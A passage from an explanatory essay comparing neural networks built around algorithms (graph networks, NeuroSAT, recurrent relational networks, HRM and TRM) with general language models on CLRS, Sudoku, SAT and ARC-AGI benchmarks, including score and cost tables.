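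The design is less general. A node that receives one message per head can't average over all its neighbours in a single step, and the current design doesn't cover every algorithm in CLRS-30. Training also depends on the hints. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova left them out, the network did not learn even breadth-first search perfectly in any setting they tried. The best versions used their states to label each node with its distance from the start. With k states, this shortcut fits small graphs but fails at distances greater than k.

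### Language models on the same algorithms

Language models need neither a graph nor separate input layers for each algorithm. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the thirty algorithms into text. For insertion sort, a model receives the list, then writes out the intermediate lists and the sorted result. This form of written reasoning shows only one variable of the algorithm, because the complete state of a large graph wouldn't fit into a small model's context window.

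The benchmark's developers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on all thirty algorithms. It performed poorly on inputs larger than those in its training data. Randomising the numbers that encode each token's position helped, but the benefit shrank quickly as inputs grew. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was given two worked examples instead of being fine-tuned, did worse than Gemma on every task.

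The paper contrasts this with graph networks, which handle inputs four times larger than in training, and suggests that producing an answer one token at a time is to blame. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because a language model's answer counts only if the entire output is correct, while graph networks get credit for each correct node. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each of 64 entries right would score 98% by the graph networks' measure and 27% by the language models'. The developers also fine-tuned only one size of Gemma, so the results don't show whether a larger model would narrow the gap.

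*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2024) combines the two kinds of network in TransNAR, a transformer that takes a problem as text and can also attend to the internal states of a graph network trained beforehand to run the algorithms. TransNAR generalised better on CLRS-Text than the transformer alone, but it also requires the problem as a graph, which removes much of the convenience of a language model.

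These experiments used small models from 2024, before long written reasoning became common, so they provide little evidence about what current language models can do. They also excluded tools. CLRS-Text disabled code execution because implementations of all thirty algorithms are easy to find online, and most leading models have probably trained on them.

In practice, code may be the strongest alternative to a network with a built-in algorithm. A language model that can run code only has to recognise the problem and write a short program, which the computer then runs exactly, whether the list has 64 entries or 64,000. People can also read and test the program, and the ability to inspect the method is the main attraction of a constrained network. However, the model's reasons for choosing that program remain hidden, and it may have misread the problem or chosen the wrong program.

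### When no one knows the algorithm

Hints come from running the algorithm, so anyone who can produce them already has a program that solves the task exactly and usually faster than a network. A network that only imitates this program is therefore of little practical use. This is clearest for the discrete network, which is guaranteed to do the same as the textbook algorithm.

Its supporters instead want to use it on raw data. Veličković and colleagues point out that a classical algorithm accepts only inputs that fit its specification. A navigation program, for example, needs a travel time for every road, but the available data might be traffic images. A network that has learned shortest paths could be connected to one that interprets the images, and the two trained together. Ibarz and colleagues cite early applications in planning, but Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that there is still no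 established benchmark for such real-world uses, so it is hard to tell how well the idea works.

The shortest-path game that Xu and colleagues used is a small example of this kind. The Bellman-Ford loop is known but the edge lengths are not, so the graph network has to learn them. An unrolled MRI network similarly combines known physics with a learned description of anatomy. Neither needs hints, because training uses only the final answers.

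If the loop is unknown too, alignment helps less. Xu and colleagues tested this with the subset-sum problem, where the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero. Graph networks did badly because no efficient step-by-step algorithm for the problem is known. A network designed around exhaustive search scored 98%, but it has to examine every subset, and a set of 30 numbers has more than a billion. When nobody knows a problem's structure, Xu and colleagues suggest an automated search over possible architectures, which would replace the designer's knowledge with computation.

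## Sudoku, satisfiability and ARC: iterative solvers against general language models

Some networks for logic puzzles pass messages along the puzzle's constraints, while others only repeat one small block many times. In 2025, two repeating networks with 27 million and 7 million parameters beat several leading language models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. By July 2026, general models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version, where the better of the two small networks had reached 8%. The general models also had far more data and compute, so their lead is only weak evidence of how much the repeated block itself limits performance.

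### Messages between Sudoku cells

Each of the 81 cells in a Sudoku shares a row, column or box with 20 others. Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, made every cell a node with edges to those 20 cells. One step of their network is

- message from i to j = f( state of i, state of j )
- new state of j = g( state of j, original content of j, sum of the messages to j )

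The network learns f and g during training and applies the same two functions to every cell at every step. An output layer then turns each cell's state into probabilities for the nine digits.

Suppose a row lacks only a 3 and a 7, in cells P and Q, and P's column already contains a 3. In the first step, a message from that column rules out 3 for P, so P must be 7. In the second step, P's message rules out 7 for Q, so Q must be 3. Harder puzzles need longer chains of deductions, and a version of the network with only one step solved none of the hardest puzzles, which have 17 given digits.

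Palm and colleagues trained the network with 32 steps and a loss on every step. It solved 94.1% of the hardest puzzles after 32 steps and 96.6% after 64, without further training. When they put the loss only on the last step, the network was less accurate and did not learn a procedure that converges.

Belief propagation solved 53.2% of the same puzzles when all cells sent their messages at once and 61.7% when they sent them in random order. A version modified for Sudoku solved 92.5%. A network that kept the graph but learned the messages and updates failed on 3.4% of puzzles, less than half the 7.5% failure rate of the best hand-written version. Transformers that follow the Tanner graph had a similar advantage on dense codes.

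An ordinary program that combines constraint propagation with search does better still. Palm and colleagues point out that it solves any 9 × 9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second. The only advantage they claim for their network is that engineers can train it together with another network, such as one that reads the puzzle from a photograph.

### A satisfiability solver trained on yes-or-no answers

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause must contain at least one true literal, which is a variable or its negation. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or b)" is true whenever b is true. As with subset-sum, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but well-engineered solvers handle practical problems with millions of variables.

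Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, built NeuroSAT, a network with one node for each literal and one for each clause. Each round has two updates:

- new state of a clause = update( old state, sum of the messages from its literals )
- new state of a literal = update( old state, state of its negation, sum of the messages from its clauses )

The training labels indicated only whether each problem had a solution. To prevent shortcuts, Selsam and colleagues generated the problems in pairs, one solvable and one not, that differed in a single literal. NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of problems with 40 variables after 26 rounds. Selsam and colleagues could also extract a solution from the states of the literals for 70% of the solvable problems, although NeuroSAT had never been shown a solution in training.

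NeuroSAT solved more of the larger problems when it ran for more rounds. With 200 variables, it solved under 10% of the solvable problems in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many. In 512 rounds, it also solved 85% of 4,888 problems derived from tasks on small graphs, such as colouring. Survey propagation, the standard message-passing algorithm for SAT, solved none of them by itself. Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT had learned a qualitatively different algorithm.

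NeuroSAT was still far behind classical solvers. One of these, MiniSat, had already solved every training problem to produce the labels. NeuroSAT also cannot prove that a problem has no solution, and keeps searching when there is none. Selsam and colleagues called it vastly less reliable than the best solvers and saw no obvious path to beating them.

Later work does not need labels from a solver. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) describes a loss that reaches zero only when an assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a network can train on problems that nobody has solved.

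### Repeating one small block

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) receives the puzzle as a list of tokens, without a constraint graph, and its designers built in little beyond repeated computation. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used two four-layer transformers, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. An outer loop feeds the resulting states back in for up to 16 passes, and training scores the answer after every pass.

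The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, derived from HRM, has a single network of two layers. It keeps a current answer y and a working state z, and one cycle for a puzzle x is

- six times: z = network( x, y, z )
- once: y = network( y, z )

The model makes 16 passes of three cycles each, and each cycle applies the same two layers seven times. The answer therefore comes from 16 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 672 layers of computation, with the weights of only two layers. The model repeats its steps like an iterative algorithm, but it learns all the formulas in training.

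For Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, both models trained on about 1,000 puzzles per benchmark. A good conventional solver backtracks 22 times per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle on average. An ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the model must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The models trained on roughly 1,000 of these tasks, each in up to 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions. The table shows the percentages solved, as the two papers report them.

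| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini-high | Undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
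| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

A TRM variant without attention reached 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme but solved no mazes. Grok 4 was already well ahead of both small models on ARC-AGI when Jolicoeur-Martineau published these results.

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the transformer matched HRM in size and training data. When trained on the full set of 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles, the transformer still reached only 16.9%, while Wang and colleagues describe HRM's accuracy as near-perfect. Deeper transformers did better, but their accuracy levelled off far below HRM's. The comparison does not match compute, since HRM runs its layers many times.

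Adding layers to TRM made it less accurate. On Sudoku-Extreme, four layers with fewer repetitions scored 79.5%, compared with 87.4% for two layers at about the same total depth. More repetitions did not always help either: accuracy fell to 84.2% when Jolicoeur-Martineau increased the depth of each pass from 42 to 72 layers. She suspects that small networks overfit less on so few examples, but has no theory of why repetition helps so much.

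### Where HRM's ARC score comes from

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then measured how changing one part of HRM at a time affected its performance on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
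| Two passes of the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | About twice as high |
| Training only on examples from the 400 evaluation tasks | From 41% to 31% |
| 30 versions of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the maximum |

HRM's two-module architecture contributed little to its performance on ARC, and part of its small advantage may come from its extra compute. The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and run with one. On ARC, repetition seems to work more as a training method than as an algorithm that improves its answer the longer it runs. On Sudoku, however, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with up to 8 passes improved when they allowed it 16.

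The other main contributor to HRM's performance was training on the evaluation tasks' worked examples, which does not leak the test answers. When HRM solves a test grid, it receives a label for the task instead of these examples, so the transformation must already be in its weights. As ARC Prize notes, HRM therefore cannot attempt a task whose label was missing from its training data. A language model can read a new task's examples and try it immediately.

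Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, analysed a released version of TRM and attributed a substantial part of its score to solving many altered versions of each task and taking a majority vote of the answers. For HRM, ARC Prize found that the altered versions mattered more in training than in the vote.

It remains unclear what algorithm the repeated block runs. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers and saw what looked like depth-first search with backtracking on Sudoku and the elimination of several candidate paths in mazes, but they say a definitive account is beyond their paper. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) intervenes on HRM's internal states for Sudoku and mazes but only reads them for ARC, because ARC tasks vary too much for interventions to be easily interpreted. Researchers have less to study in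 a small tied network than in a language model, but they can't tell what it computes from its form alone.

### General models overtake on ARC-AGI

In 2026, general models moved far ahead on both versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize lists these results, among others:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 |
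| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | 95.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 14, 2026 | 87.5 | 42.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, is a thousand times the size of HRM but small for a current language model.

The small solvers are not clearly cheaper to use. The next table gives 2025 costs on ARC-AGI-2. The figure for NVARC, which won that year's competition, comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The figures for the two systems below it come from a copy of ARC Prize's December results on the Longterm Wiki.

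| System | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | $1.68 |
| NVARC | 24 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's refinement system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | $30 |

HRM is expensive for its size because its cost includes training on the tasks. Users of a language model pay only for its answers, although the price may recover some of the cost of training. TRM probably costs about as much as HRM. TRM's ARC runs took around three days on four H100 graphics cards. At an assumed $2.50 per card per hour, that is about $1.80 for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge calls GPT-5.6's cost per task on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 negligible, but gives no figure.

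Papers on small solvers still rely on comparisons with older language models. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that every large reasoning model tested scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme and suggests that pretraining alone does not transfer to this kind of reasoning. But it took those scores from earlier papers, which tested models from early 2025. On ARC, it acknowledges that Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of all the recursive models. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (October 2026) still cites DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that language models struggle on ARC. These papers do not show whether small solvers still lead newer language models on Sudoku.

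A general model that can run code would probably not need a built-in solver for Sudoku or for the textbook algorithms. General models already use code on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the pairs of grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote its own programs when it had a place to run them. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. The general model thus produced a readable solver without having one built into its architecture.

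### Why this is a weak test of the bitter lesson

The apparent win for scale in these results does not test Sutton's argument, which is about how a method improves as its own compute grows. Nobody has measured that here. TRM's ARC training used at most about 10²¹ FLOPs, assuming its four graphics cards ran at peak speed, while the largest language models of 2024 used about 10²⁵. Adding layers did not improve TRM, but it was trained on only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, so this reveals little about how it would perform with more data.

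The training data also differ. Language models learn from a large share of the public internet, including discussions of ARC and many similar puzzles, while TRM starts from random weights and trains on almost nothing except the benchmark. The test tasks differ too, since the 2025 papers report HRM's and TRM's scores on public tasks but many of the language models' scores on hidden ones. HRM's score fell by 9 points when ARC Prize tested it on hidden tasks.

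The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used similar features.

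General language models also iterate. A model that reasons in writing applies the same weights once for every word, and each new word depends on the steps already written. Poetiq's system adds a refinement loop around such a model. The results therefore count against small networks trained only on the benchmark, but not against iteration itself.

### Repetition inside language models

A looped language model repeats a block of layers before it predicts each word. If a block of 12 layers runs four times, the model should beat a 12-layer transformer, since it does four times the computation. Measuring how much performance the model loses by tying its weights requires a comparison with a 48-layer transformer.

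The Universal Transformer, an early design of this type, performed well against models with the same number of parameters in experiments by Kuang and colleagues. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, it performed less well for the amount of compute it used. Sharing weights hurt the performance of the MRI networks much less.

A Sudoku solver, unlike a language model, needs few facts and many steps, which may be why repetition helped HRM and TRM so much. The two language-model experiments included no puzzles of this kind, so they may understate how much repetition could improve a general model's reasoning.
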